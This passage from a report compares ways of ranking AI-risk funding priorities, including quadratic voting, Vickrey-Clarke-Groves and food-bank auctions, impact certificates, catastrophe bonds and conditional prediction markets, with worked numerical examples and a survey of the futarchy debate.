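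AI safety funders have tried other ways of involving more people. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invites the community to publicly endorse and comment on applications, so that donors can find small projects that large funds overlook. Endorsements are free, so people can again exaggerate their support, but commenters can explain why a project deserves money.

### Breadth of support and technical risks

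Quadratic funding mainly measures how broadly participants support each project. This is useful when they know the subject firsthand, as with a coworking space or software they use every day. It is much less useful for a risk that only a few specialists understand, because the number of supporters then depends mostly on how easy the risk is to explain.

In the invented example, this could lose most of the achievable value. If a fund divided $10 million in proportion to the matches, C would get $9.7 million, A about $300,000 and B nothing. The total value would be about 11, using the marginal-value curves from the start of the report and assuming that the money C couldn't use did no harm. An equal split would achieve 64, and the best split 74. Support from real donors would probably be less lopsided, but an obscure line of research could easily be in B's position.

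Quadratic voting by a panel of named experts avoids much of this trouble. Nobody can open false accounts, the organisers can choose people who understand the risks, and each extra vote still uses more credits than the last. But friends on the panel can trade votes, and specialists can favour their own fields. The votes also don't measure how much good the next dollar would do unless panel members vote on specific sums.

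The public has a stronger claim to vote on trade-offs, such as how much to spend on preventing deaths compared with protecting elections. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and a large, varied group of voters is an advantage. The organisers would still have to decide who may vote, and no voting formula can account for the preferences of people they exclude.

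## Auctions with real or artificial money

Bidders in an auction set the price, so the organiser can learn something from it, whereas quadratic voting fixes the cost of each vote in advance. A funder can auction several things that bear on how the risk of losing control of AI systems ranks against other risks, although the risk itself cannot be sold.

| What is for sale | Who bids | What the price reveals | What it leaves out |
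|---|---|---|---|
| A decision between public projects | Funders and others who would benefit | How much each would pay to change the decision | People who don't bid or can't pay |
| A research contract | Teams that could do the work | What the work costs | How much good the work would do |
| Scarce goods, priced in special credits | Members, each with a budget of credits | What each would give up to get one item rather than another | Whether an item is worth its cost in dollars |
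| A share of a later reward for success | Investors | What they expect a later funder to pay | Harm, and anything that funder doesn't value |
| Cover against a loss | Companies that want cover and investors who provide it | The chance and size of the insured loss, plus a charge for bearing it | Harm to people outside the contract |

### Paying to change a decision

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. As Ausubel and Milgrom explain in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so they have no reason to bid anything except what the item is worth to them.

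Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea in the early 1970s to decisions that affect a whole group. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, participants report what each option is worth to them in money, and the organiser chooses the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays the amount by which their report reduced the value to everyone else.

In an invented example, three funders must choose between projects A and B. A is worth $6 million to Ines, while B is worth $4 million to Karl and $3 million to Mei. B wins by $7 million to $6 million. Without Karl, A would have won by 6 to 3. His report therefore loses Ines $6 million in value and gives Mei $3 million, so he pays the difference, $3 million. Without Mei, A would have won by 6 to 4, so she pays $2 million. Ines pays nothing because her report didn't change the result.

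Karl pays $3 million if B wins, whatever number he reports, so he would gain nothing by exaggerating. If he reported less than $3 million, he would save that amount but lose a project worth $4 million to him. Ines could make A win by reporting more than $7 million, but she would then pay $7 million for a project worth $6 million to her. In general, a participant ends up with their own true value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount they can't influence. The organiser picks the option with the highest reported total, so an honest report makes the organiser pick the option that is best for that participant.

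This protects against people who lie alone, but not against groups who lie together. If Karl and Mei both report 10, B wins by 20 to 6. If either one were removed, B would still win by 10 to 6, so neither is pivotal (changes the result) and both pay nothing. If B were worth only $1 million to each of them, honest reports would choose A by 6 to 2, but two reports of 10 would still win B for free, and the group as a whole would lose $4 million of value. Ausubel and Milgrom show that a single bidder can do the same by bidding under two names, which is a Sybil attack.

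Karl would gain nothing by reporting honestly again, so the deal is likely to hold, unlike the sham project in quadratic funding. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) finds the same weakness in Vickrey auctions for a single item.

The $5 million that Karl and Mei pay when everyone is honest creates another problem. If the organiser shared it equally among the three funders, Ines could gain by reporting 6.9 instead of 6. B would still win, but Karl and Mei would pay $6.8 million between them, and her share would rise from about $1.67 million to $2.27 million.

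The organiser can return some of the money if nobody's rebate depends on their own report. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) sets out this method for public projects. For example, the organiser could give each funder a third of the smallest total the group could have paid across all the values that funder might have reported for their preferred project. Karl would get back $1 million, Mei about $0.67 million and Ines nothing, so two-thirds of the money would still have to leave the group. According to *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), a rebate rule that is best for very large groups is not the best for small ones, and a group of AI safety funders would be small.

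Giving the remaining money to charity doesn't fully solve the problem when the bidders are philanthropists. A funder who likes the charity loses little by paying, and so has less reason to bid honestly.

Bids also depend on what people can afford. Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a radio spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The seller could not have known from the bidding that the licence was worth more to that bidder. If Karl had only $2 million, he couldn't pay the $3 million it would cost him to change the decision, and A would win even though B is worth more in total.

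Ranking many projects would also require more from participants than making a single choice. If the value of each project depends on which others go ahead, participants have to value every combination. For the 24 risks in the Delphi study, that would mean almost 16.8 million values from each person. As far as Rothkopf knew in 2007, nobody had used the general mechanism in real commerce.

### Food banks and their artificial currency

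Organisers can remove the advantage of wealth by issuing their own currency. The best field evidence comes from Feeding America, a nonprofit that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. In 2005 it replaced central assignment with an auction. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the auction, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

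Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue, and those in poorer areas moved up faster. Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept. The food bank lost its place whether it accepted or refused. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and didn't know what else they had, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Similarly, a grantmaker who doesn't know what other donors fund can easily give money to work that already has enough.

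Feeding America now gives food banks an artificial currency called shares, with more going to areas of greater need. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares according to need. Food banks can also save shares, bid jointly, or sell food they don't want, and smaller ones can borrow shares without interest. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

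Winners pay what they bid. Prendergast had argued for charging them the second-highest bid, but others on the design committee thought this rule was clearer. The auction is not incentive-compatible, because a food bank that expects little competition does better to bid less than a load is worth to it.

From 2005 to 2011, food banks bidding at auction paid as much for a pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce. Cereal was scarce, whereas food banks already had so many vegetables from other donors that another pound was worth very little to them. The auction therefore measured the marginal value of vegetables rather than their overall importance. A survey asking food banks how important vegetables are would probably have missed this.

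Before the change, the supply of food was 200–220 million pounds a year. It rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. Food that food banks sold to each other added about 12 million pounds a year. In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that sending food to the food banks that wanted it raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that donations grew by more than 100 million pounds. The whole network changed systems at once, leaving no comparison group, so some of the growth in donations may have had other causes.

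Many food bank directors feared that an auction would hurt small food banks. John Arnold, a member of the design committee, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist," but later became one of the system's keenest supporters. Small food banks ended up with 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones. As of Prendergast's 2017 account, the committee that Feeding America set up to hear complaints about fairness had received none.

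Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old queue. Compared with the queue, the auction did as much good as supplying 32.7% more food, and it left about 88% of food banks better off. Altmann could not observe the food banks' stocks, so these figures depend on a model of them.

Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load, and 48% to offering loads in batches instead of one at a time. A grantmaker could get some of the benefit of batching without an auction by comparing applications side by side instead of deciding on each one as it arrives.

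Setting budgets according to need doesn't guarantee that the neediest bidder wins. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a truckload of baby formula to a New York food bank that bid 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank's entire balance. The price doesn't show whether families in New York needed the formula more.

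### Private goods and repeated bidding

Much AI safety research is a public good, unlike baby formula, which can't feed anyone in Missouri if it goes to New York. If experts bid for research with credits, each would have a reason to let the others pay, so the prices would understate the value of projects everyone wanted.

Prendergast also points out that artificial currency works only if people are willing to save it. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that dislikes today's loads can expect better ones soon. Food banks also expect to keep bidding indefinitely. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has run its main round once a year, with a partly new group of evaluators each time. If credits expired at the end of each round, evaluators would lose nothing by spending their last ones on projects they barely cared about.

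Food bank managers know their own needs better than AI risk experts know the value of a research project. A manager can look in the warehouse and soon finds out whether a load of food was useful. An expert who bids on a new line of safety research is guessing at its effects and may never learn what they were.

Auctions in artificial currency would suit resources that teams need repeatedly but only one team can use at a time, such as computing time in a laboratory. The prices would show which team most wanted the computers in a given week, but wouldn't rank the risks the teams were studying.

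### Reverse auctions for research

In a reverse auction, sellers compete to offer the buyer the best price. Governments use them to buy conservation. Under the US Conservation Reserve Program, farmers state the yearly payment they would accept to stop farming a piece of land, and the Department of Agriculture scores their offers on environmental benefit and cost.

A fund could buy research in the same way. Suppose three teams could run the same safety tests, at costs of $300,000, $400,000 and $600,000. If the fund pays the winner its own bid, the cheapest team has reason to bid just under $400,000. If the fund gives the job to the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid, the cheapest team can safely bid $300,000 and will receive $400,000.

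However, honest bids can cause problems after the auction. Rothkopf imagines a contractor who wins a government construction project with an honest bid of $100 million and is paid the next-lowest bid, $150 million. Banks, unions and subcontractors then know that the contractor has $50 million to spare and can ask for more. The government also has to explain why it is paying $50 million more than the winner asked for. Contractors who foresee this will bid above their true costs.

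When teams offer different work, the fund also needs experts to judge the value of each project, because the auction can reveal only what the research costs. Suppose one team asks for $300,000 for research that a panel scores at 6, and another asks for $400,000 for research that scores 10. The second project wins because it offers 25 points per million dollars, compared with 20 for the first. The first project would have won, with about 27 points per million, if the panel had scored it at 8.

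Awarding work to the lowest bidder works best for a well-defined job, such as running an agreed set of tests on a new AI model. For open-ended research, the lowest bid may come from a team that has misunderstood the problem or plans to do less.

### Impact certificates

A funder can also pay for results after the work is finished. But most projects need money before they start, and impact certificates are one way to raise it. Investors buy shares in the credit for a charitable project, and if the project succeeds, a funder buys the shares from them.

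In an example from Manifund, a forecasting project needs $5,000, and an investor buys half of its certificates for $3,000. The forecasts help hospitals prepare for a pandemic, a foundation values the work at $18,000, and the investor sells the half share for $9,000. The price investors pay at the start is therefore a prediction of what a later funder will think the project was worth.

Scott Alexander and Manifold, a prediction market company, tested this in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. According to *Impact market mini grants results*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects. Five judges later valued each project, and the organisers offered to pay the median valuation. The offers totalled $21,125, and only one project made a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125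 and the number of profitable projects to three.

Investors often failed to predict what the judges would want. The judges saw little use in the project that raised the most, which received $8,000 to subsidise prediction markets on the website Polymarket. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site based on prediction markets, which the judges valued at $6,000. Its founder had valued it at $20,000, so an investor who accepted that price would have lost money even though the project was one of the best.

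The judges also disagreed. One recommended paying $50,000 for a project in India, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Investors had to predict the opinions of a small panel, so they could assess a project correctly and still lose money. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

In 2024 Alexander's grants programme gave $1.35 million to 33 projects and let rejected applicants sell certificates. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed to consider rewarding successful projects in 2025. Manifund, which ran the market, reported that investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Interest was weaker than Manifund had hoped, so it gave 24 people $500 each to invest. This was a hard test for certificates, because most of the obviously good projects had already received grants. Astral Codex Ten also explained that investors could use their winnings only for charity, which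 removed the usual reason to invest.

Manifund ran another trial for projects that would help Manifold's users. The best projects received no investment at the start, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. After three programmes, it had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. In *What happened to impact markets*, one of Manifund's founders still calls impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale, but admits that they aren't worth the complication in small trials.

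Certificate prices also fail to reflect harm, because they can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 of harm. On average it does $350,000 of harm, but an investor who expects a funder to pay the full value of a success could pay up to $100,000 for its certificate. This makes certificates risky for research that could help attackers as well as defenders.

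Even after a project is finished, the later funder can't see what would have happened without it. Certificates are more useful when results are easy to check, for example when a team promises a testing tool and the funder can count how many laboratories use it.

### Insurance premiums and catastrophe bonds

The premiums that companies already pay for insurance contain information about risk, because they cover the claims the insurer expects, plus its costs and a charge for uncertainty. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to help them set premiums, and a single catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, as Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

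*Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore suggests special arrangements for the largest AI risks, such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, government support or catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a high yearly payment, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

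Reti and Weil (2026) propose such bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that amount, so the coupon would be 10–14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy $350–500 million of cover. Each developer's coupon would depend on an independent safety rating, so safer companies would pay less.

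Those figures are estimates, and even a real coupon would not measure the risk directly. For existing catastrophe bonds, the extra return has been roughly two to five times the expected loss, so a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% to 4%. Investors would probably demand an even higher return on AI bonds, because an AI disaster could also sharply lower the value of the technology shares they own.

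*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes bonds that pay out after "rogue" AI behaviour, in which a system departs from its stated objectives or safety policies and causes harm. Each developer would define the event that triggers its own bond. Independent auditors would rate how well the developer manages its risks, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand. If the event happened, the investors' money would go to the victims.

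In their model, an investor can put $1 into a safe asset and get back r dollars, or put it into a bond. The bond pays R dollars if nothing goes wrong and nothing if the trigger event happens, which has probability p. Competition between investors moves R until the two choices are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose the safe asset returns 4% and the chance of the trigger event is 2%. An investor who doesn't mind risk would accept a 6.1% return on the bond. The required return is 7.8% if a is 1 and 23.4% if a is 3. An outsider who sees only the return can't tell whether investors expect a disaster or dislike risk.

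Papyshev and colleagues' model implies that investors would accept lower returns from developers who define the trigger too narrowly, because a narrower trigger makes investors less likely to lose their money. Papyshev and colleagues instead expect investors to demand higher returns from these developers. If the model is right, a developer could look safer by leaving out the harms it was most likely to cause. Auditors or regulators would have to require the same trigger for every developer to make the returns comparable.

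Investors would also have to agree on how to tell whether the event had happened. Reti and Weil point out that a court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. Bonds could also pay out when total losses across the industry exceed a limit, but careful developers would then share the cost of a careless developer's mistakes.

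The price of a bond reflects what its holders could lose, which may be far less than the harm to everyone. Suppose the holders of a $500 million bond lose all of it if an AI-assisted attack causes more than $1 billion of damage. They lose the same amount whether the damage is just over $1 billion or $1 trillion. Bonds on two risks with the same chance of passing the limit would therefore have the same price, even if one risk could do a thousand times as much damage. Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so investors also have no reason to charge for that risk.

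A funder could still learn from comparing bonds with the same terms. If investors demand a higher return for covering cyberattacks than for covering biological attacks, they probably think a cyberattack is more likely to exceed the limit. The funder would then need separate estimates of how much damage each kind of attack could do and how much of that damage another dollar would prevent.

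## Running prediction markets on AI risks

The return on a catastrophe bond reflects both the chance of a disaster and a charge for bearing the loss. A prediction market prices the chance more directly. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. For example, the Pew Research Center describes a "yes" contract that costs 40 cents and pays $1, which implies a 40% chance.

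### Writing the question and opening the market

The organiser first writes a question with a threshold, a deadline and a source for settling it, such as "Will a US government agency report, before 2029, a cyberattack that used AI and did at least $1 billion of damage?" A vaguer question, such as "Will AI cause a serious cyberattack by 2028?", would lead to arguments about "cause" and "serious". Even with the precise question, traders would have to predict the report as well as the attack, because such an attack could happen without any agency mentioning AI.

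Traders also need someone to trade with. A question about AI risk may attract only a few experts, so the organiser can pay for a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Trading then opens and continues until the event happens or the deadline passes, and the organiser pays the winners. A funder who wants to use the price before then should average it over several days, because one late trade can move the price.

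### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known automatic market maker. His *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) starts from scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to how much probability they gave to what happened. In his version, anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the score of the new forecast and pay the score of the old one.

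This is equivalent to selling contracts. Let y and n be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, each of which pays $1 if it is right. The market maker calculates a cost function,

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their trade increases C. The price of the next "yes" contract is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses b. A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases what the sponsor can lose.

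Suppose b is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents. An expert who believes the chance is 60% buys 405 "yes" contracts for $223, which moves the price to 60 cents. The expert makes $182 if the event happens and loses the $223 if it doesn't. In general, moving the price from r to s earns b ln(s/r) if the event happens and b ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. A trader's expected profit, based on their own probabilities, is highest when s equals the probability they assign to the event.

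The rule is therefore incentive-compatible for someone who trades once and cares only about average winnings. A trader who can trade again later may earn more by misleading the others first, and the payments may not be enough to deter a trader from lying to get a particular project funded.

If a second expert then moves the price from 60 to 80 cents and the event happens, that expert makes $288. The sponsor pays the two experts $470 in total, the same amount one person would have earned by moving the price from 50 to 80 cents. The number of traders doesn't affect the cost. Starting from 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or $693.

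The sponsor can reduce the expected cost by setting the starting price at their own best guess of the event's probability. If that price is 10 cents, the sponsor should expect to lose at most $325, although the loss could reach $2,303 if the event happens.

A funder could open a market on each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study for at most about $16,600, with every price starting at 50 cents. But an expert who moved one of those prices to 60 cents would expect to earn only $20, which hardly pays for an hour's thought. To raise the expected reward for the same correction to $2,000, the funder would have to set the liquidity parameter, b, to $100,000 and risk losing up to $69,300 per question.

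Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that a market scoring rule works as an ordinary scoring rule with one trader and as a market with many. It therefore suits specialised risks, where the organiser may find only three or four people worth asking.

### AI questions open in 2025 and 2026

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) reports that public prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars in trades a month. Much of this is sports betting, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in figures reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

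Questions about AI catastrophes are mostly on sites that don't use real money. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, without trading. In October 2025, the forecast on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2%. AGI here means AI with roughly human-level general abilities. On Manifold, people trade with play money. One Manifold question is *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?*, where p(doom) is a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In April 2025, traders gave a 67% chance that the median would be above 10% and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%.

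The real-money questions closest to AI risk are about what companies and governments will do. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a price from 10 October. Anthropic might pause because it had found a danger or because it was being careful, so the price is hard to interpret as a measure of risk. The contract in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* appears to come from Kalshi and uses the Library of Congress for settlement.

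The table compares participation in some AI questions. The money figures come from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and from two sites that track markets, Orrery's *AI prediction markets* and Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*.

| Question | Date | Probability | Money or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will an AI failure cause it? | June 2026 | 25% | 468 forecasters |
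| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it cut the population by at least 95%? | June 2026 | 30% | 329 forecasters |
| Will AI cut the population below 5,000 before 2100? | October 2025 | 2% | 76 forecasters |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | April 2026 | 16% | At most $11,500 listed |
| Will OpenAI have the best AI model at the end of April? | April 2026 | 8% | $307,100 in one day |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | November 2026 | 66% for $1.5–1.75 trillion | $319,365 |

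Traders bet far more on which company is ahead than on when AGI will arrive, and the catastrophe questions involve no money. The first two rows together imply that 7.5% of global catastrophes would be AI disasters that cut the population by at least 95%. But different groups answered the two questions, and nobody loses money if the answers are inconsistent.

### A probability is not a priority

A market price shows only how likely a harm is. Suppose prices give a 30% chance of a large AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 and a 2% chance of a serious loss of control. If the attack would do $3 billion of damage on average and the loss of control $500 billion, the expected losses are $0.9 billion and $10 billion, so loss of control is the larger risk even though it is much less likely.

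Now suppose another $1 million of spending would remove 1% of the expected loss from cyberattacks but only 0.01% of the expected loss from loss of control. The money would prevent $9 million of expected loss if spent on cyberattacks or $1 million if spent on loss of control, so the next dollar should go to cyberattacks. The price of a contract on either event doesn't show how large the damage would be or how much the spending would reduce the expected loss.

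Organisers can use a market to estimate the size of an outcome by selling contracts on several ranges. Polymarket does this for Anthropic's valuation, with seven ranges from below $1.25 trillion to above $2.5 trillion. A market on cyberattack damage could use ranges such as $1–10 billion and $10–100 billion, and the funder could calculate the expected loss from the prices. The top range would still make this calculation difficult, because its contract would pay the same for any loss above the range's lower limit.

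### Markets on the effect of a grant

A conditional market is a prediction market whose trades are refunded unless a stated condition is met. To estimate what a safety programme would achieve, a funder can open two of them. Traders in both bet on whether a given harm will happen, but trades in the first stand only if the funder pays for the programme, and trades in the second stand only if the funder doesn't. If a contract that pays $1 if the harm happens trades at 12 cents in the first market and 16 cents in the second, the programme seems to lower the chance of harm by four percentage points.

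Hanson's *Conditional Markets* builds the same comparison from ordinary contracts, using the example of moving troops before a possible war. For a funding decision, suppose a contract that pays $1 if the programme is funded costs 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if the programme is funded and the harm still happens costs 6 cents. The chance of harm with funding is then 6/50, or 12%. Under the logarithmic rule, a bet on harm given funding doesn't change the estimated chance of funding, so an expert on the programme doesn't need an opinion on whether it will be funded.

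Hanson suggested this use to a grantmaker. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014) describe his proposal that an aid organisation open markets on how much each of several projects, such as water purification, would reduce deaths. The organisation could then fund the projects with the largest predicted effects.

Conditional markets could also produce a marginal-value curve. If they price the chance of harm at 16% with no funding, 13% with $5 million and 12% with $10 million, the first $5 million lowers it by three percentage points and the second by one. Of all the markets described here, this comes closest to measuring what a funder needs to know, but only if the money causes the differences between prices.

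### When the decision carries news

Conditional markets can mislead because a price conditional on a decision reflects what the decision would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but trials suggest that taking vitamin D does little. People with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier.

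This is a serious problem for AI safety funding, because funders often act when they are worried. Suppose the danger from a new kind of AI system is equally likely to be high or low. Without a safety programme, the chance of harm is 30% if the danger is high and 5% if it is low. The programme cuts either risk by a fifth, to 24% or 4%. The funder has seen confidential test results and pays for the programme 80% of the time when the danger is high and 20% of the time when it is low.

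Traders who know all this should price harm at 20 cents if the programme is funded, because funding would suggest that the danger is high, and at 10 cents if it is not. These prices make the programme seem to double the risk, although it reduces the risk in every case.

| Trades that count | Harm with funding | Harm without funding |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the funder deciding | 20% | 10% |
| All, with a coin deciding 5% of cases | 19.7% | 10.4% |
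| Only those in cases a coin decides | 14% | 17.5% |
| Funded cases, compared with cases the funder would have accepted but rejected at random | 20% | 25% |

If a funder decides a few cases at random and refunds the trades on all the others, the fact that a case was funded gives traders no information about it, so prices show the true average effect of funding. Random decisions help little if trades on the other cases still count. The drawback of refunds is that traders get their money back 95% of the time, which cuts their expected profit by 95%. A funder with many markets can compensate by letting traders use the same money in all of them, since only a few will count.

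Funding bad programmes at random is also expensive. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a decision maker would otherwise accept, because leaving things as they are is usually better than making an unwanted change. Hanson expected this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. A commenter asked whether the trades would need to depend on the decision being random, and in the example they would. If the random rejections are mixed with the funder's deliberate ones, the price of harm without funding rises only from 10 to about 10.7 cents. Counting only the random rejections gives the last row of the table, which correctly shows that the programme removes a fifth of the risk in the cases the funder would have accepted.

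### The 2025 debate about futarchy

Hanson also proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use conditional markets to choose policies. Critics pointed out the confounding problem long before 2025. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a society that adopts futarchy and makes a wrong decision because of it. Dynomight's essay drew more attention because it included an example people could test.

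In the example, traders can bet on each of two coins landing heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, and refunds bets on the other. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B, because if other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

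Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold. B's true nature was to be revealed 24 hours before the end. The price of B rose to about 90%. Dynomight had predicted the bias, and it appeared among traders who knew all the rules.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this if the organiser still refunds bets when the price is too low. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the refunded cases will pay the same price for the contract, because neither can win or lose anything in those cases.

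In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices in the coin example were biased, but argued that organisers can avoid the problem. The bias arises when new information appears after traders set a price and the decision depends on that information. Hanson suggested letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision just before making it. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were correct by the time the market closed.

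Dynomight answered this by making the closing time unpredictable. Each day, there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes and a one-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. With the odds in this example, B should trade at about 74 cents until one of these happens, so the bias lasts until the decision. Hanson replied that the organiser could hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

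A commenter on Dynomight's essay offered a narrower defence. Buying a contract on an unlikely option is cheap because the trader will probably get a refund. Once the option looks likely to win, traders can no longer expect a refund, so those who think it is bad should sell. On this view, the prices of losing options may be too high while the winner is still the best choice. The argument fails when important news can arrive between the trade and the decision, as it did in the coin market.

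Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, compared the coin example to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that doesn't make them worthless. It also described a second experiment, in which Manifold users used conditional markets to choose their moves in rock paper scissors and beat one opponent 4–3. Random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence for futarchy.

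A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision and nobody has inside information about the decision maker. Its example is a bailout before a possible financial crisis. If traders expect the market to approve a bailout only when a crisis is coming, they will predict bad results after approval, and the market may reject a bailout that would have helped. A market could reject an emergency programme against loss of control for the same reason. The essay's best evidence from a real organisation is a trial at Ford, where conditional markets on new car features were too optimistic about the unpopular ones. That evidence is weak because Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them.

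Hanson accepts that the bias exists, and Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics. They disagree about how often organisers can meet the conditions for unbiased prices. For AI risks, those conditions look hard to meet. A funder reads confidential applications and may hear about dangerous capabilities before the public does. The AI regulation contract on Solflare also bans anyone with important non-public information from trading, which rules out the insiders whose trades Hanson relies on. A funder that can't reveal what it knows should randomise decisions or treat the prices as weak evidence.

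### Questions that take years to settle

Even if a question is perfectly worded, its market price can understate the probability if the question takes ten years to settle. At 5% interest, a contract with a 10% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth about 6 cents today.

Overpricing can last even longer than underpricing. Suppose the price is 12 cents and a trader knows the true chance is 10%. The trader can buy "no" for 88 cents and expect to receive 90 cents in ten years, a return of about 0.2% a year. Anyone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere won't bother to correct the price.

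The next table shows how far the price must be from a true probability of 10% for a trader to earn 5% a year by correcting it. It assumes that the exchange pays no interest and charges no fees, and that traders care only about average returns.

| Years until the question settles | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 cents | 14.3 cents |
| 5 | 7.8 cents | 29.5 cents |
| 10 | 6.1 cents | 44.7 cents |
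| 25 | 3.0 cents | 73.4 cents |

Over 25 years, almost any price is consistent with a true chance of 10%. An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, or by holding it in shares that rise in value. Without such an arrangement, real-money prices for 2050 deserve very little trust.

Refunds reduce the returns in conditional markets further. In an example from Manifold's newsletter, a trader thinks a conditional price of 50% should be 80%, and there is an even chance of a refund. The trader would expect to turn 50 cents into 65 cents, which is about 5.4% a year over five years. This is more than the 4% from a savings account, though the newsletter concludes that the bet isn't worth making. If the trader thought the right price was 60%, the return would be only 1.9% a year. Traders may therefore still bet against large mistakes but leave ten-point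 mistakes uncorrected.

### Bets on extinction

A contract that pays out only if humans go extinct is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is, because nobody will be alive to collect. Sellers never have to pay, so the price should fall towards zero even if everyone expects extinction. Awarding points instead of money doesn't solve the problem, because if forecasters are scored only in futures where people survive, they get the best score by answering as close to zero as the site allows. The 2% forecast on Metaculus therefore depends on forecasters wanting to be honest, since the scoring gives them no reason to be.

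Two people can partly avoid this problem if the one who doubts the catastrophe pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet works like a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation.

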